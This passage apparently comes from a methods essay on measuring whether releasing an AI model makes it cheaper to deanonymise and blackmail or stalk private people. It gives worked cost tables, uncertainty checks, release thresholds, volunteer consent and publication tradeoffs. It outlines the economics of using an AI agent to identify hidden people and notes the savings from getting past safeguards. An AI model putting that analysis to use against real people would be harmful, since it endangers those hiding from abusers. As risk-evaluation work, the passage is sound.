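To get the cost of the whole attack, suppose that one correct name in five leads to a payment and that everything after the search costs $200 per payment, roughly as in the blackmailer's cost sheet. For people who are hard to find, the released model correctly names 20 out of 200. Each correct name therefore costs $9 / 0.1 = $90, and each payment costs 5 × $90 + $200 = $650. The other results are below, with the number of correct names in brackets.

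| Cost per payment | People | Open-weight model | New model, no safeguards | New model, as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | $600 (26) | $258 (24) | $250 (32) | $290 (20) |
| Average | $1,067 (12) | $340 (10) | $280 (20) | $350 (12) |
| Hard to find | $5,400 (10) | $3,700 (2) | $467 (30) | $650 (20) |

The release doesn't make attacks on the first two groups any cheaper, since the open-weight model already costs slightly less. For people who are hard to find, the cost falls from $3,700 to $650. If a payment is worth $1,000, these people, who make up 60% of the forum's users, become worth attacking for the first time. This change would have been hard to see in an average over all 280 volunteers, which gives a cost uplift of only 1.07.

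The evaluator next has to check whether chance could explain the result. When an agent finds 20 people out of 200, the true rate is probably between 6% and 15%, which puts the cost per payment between $500 and $920, entirely below $1,000. If the agent had found four out of only 40, the range would have been $390 to $1,800, and the test would not have settled the question. The open-weight model's two successes in 200 imply a cost of at least about $1,180, so this group was probably not worth attacking before.

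Other assumptions could still change the answer. If only one correct name in nine led to a payment, each payment would cost $1,010 and the attack would lose money. Eighty hours of set-up by an engineer charging $60 an hour would cost $4,800, or $48 an account for a blackmailer with 100 accounts. Each payment from someone who is hard to find would then cost him $3,050, but it would cost a gang with 10,000 accounts only $674. The release would therefore mainly help large gangs, unless someone shared the software.

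Following its rule, the developer strengthens the safeguards, for example by closing accounts that repeatedly try to identify private individuals. New testers then search again for the 200 people who are hard to find. Each attempt now costs $12, and the testers find only two people. The cost per payment rises to $6,200, and is at least about $1,880 even after allowing for chance, so the developer can release the model.

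Stronger safeguards would add nothing for this group, because a blackmailer would now use the open-weight model and spend $3,700 per payment obtained. That figure will fall as open-weight models improve. The developer should also watch for ways around the safeguards, since a blackmailer who bypasses them would spend only $467 per payment.

### Setting a threshold

A threshold should depend on how many people become worth attacking, not on cost uplift alone. In the example, the 5.7-fold fall in cost makes it worthwhile to attack hard-to-find people if a payment is worth $1,000, but not if it is worth $500. The developer should set the threshold before seeing any results.

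The evaluation needs a separate threshold for attackers who don't want money, based on their chance of success. The investigators found 5% of the hard-to-find people, and the first version of the released model found 10%, so a stalker's chance would double. A developer might reasonably treat that increase as unacceptable for people hiding from an abuser, whatever the attack costs.

A model that refuses to look into private individuals would also frustrate users with legitimate reasons to search, such as checking a landlord or looking for a lost relative. 爱范儿 reports that, after reading their own dossiers, 42% of participants in Paleka and colleagues' study said AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% said they should usually help. These participants had just seen what an agent could find out about them, so the general public might be less opposed to profiling. A developer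 could first take a less drastic step, such as limiting how many people one account can investigate.

### Consent and publication

A volunteer can consent to a search for their own information, but not on behalf of their family. Antipov reports that one dossier revealed a volunteer's relative had been in a psychiatric institution. 爱范儿 describes another that covered the disappearance of a volunteer's father, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know about. More than a quarter of participants thought the information in their dossier could seriously harm them or people close to them.

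An evaluator should have an ethics committee review the plan, as Paleka and colleagues did, and tell volunteers that the search may turn up secrets about other people. The evaluator can instruct the agent to leave out relatives' medical details, although this makes it less like an attacker's agent. Volunteers should be able to withdraw at any time, and the evaluator should keep the dossiers only as long as scoring requires.

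Lermen and colleagues tested only Hacker News and Reddit accounts whose owners were already known. This protects people who want to stay anonymous but also leaves them out of the results.

Publishing the method could lower the cost of the attack it measures. In the worked example, free software would save a small blackmailer $48 an account. Paleka and colleagues withheld their agent, and Lermen and colleagues withheld their prompts and tool settings as well. Withholding these details prevents other researchers from fully checking the results. A reasonable compromise is to publish the cost log, success rates and scoring rules, and let a few trusted outsiders rerun the test.

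### When the estimates are too uncertain

A sceptic could object that these calculations involve too much guesswork to guide a decision to release a model. Nobody knows exactly what an attacker's hour is worth or how many victims pay, and model prices can fall tenfold in a year. A refusal rate, by comparison, is easy to measure precisely.

But as in the first blackmail example, a rough estimate is often enough. Here, the first version of the release makes people who are hard to find worth attacking for any payment between $650 and $3,700. Valuing the attacker's time at $10 an hour instead of $25 lowers that range to about $460 to $2,200, so the answer for a $1,000 payment stays the same. A developer who relies on refusal rates also has to make assumptions about costs, because a 90% refusal rate could add 30 cents or $30 to the cost of a correct name.

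If the plausible range includes the threshold, the evaluator should collect better data on the assumption that affects the answer most. In the example, that is probably the share of people who pay, which no ethical experiment can measure directly. Police records or interviews with former scammers might narrow the estimate. If they don't, the developer could adopt cheap safeguards anyway and report that the test was inconclusive.

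A cost test is a poor way to forecast the total number of victims, which depends on how many criminals take up the attack and how banks, websites and the police respond. A developer who wants to release a model could also wait to see the results and then choose assumptions that make it look safe. Recording the assumptions in advance would make this harder. If the developer publishes the cost log, readers can redo the calculation with their own assumptions, such as valuing a blackmailer's hour at $5.
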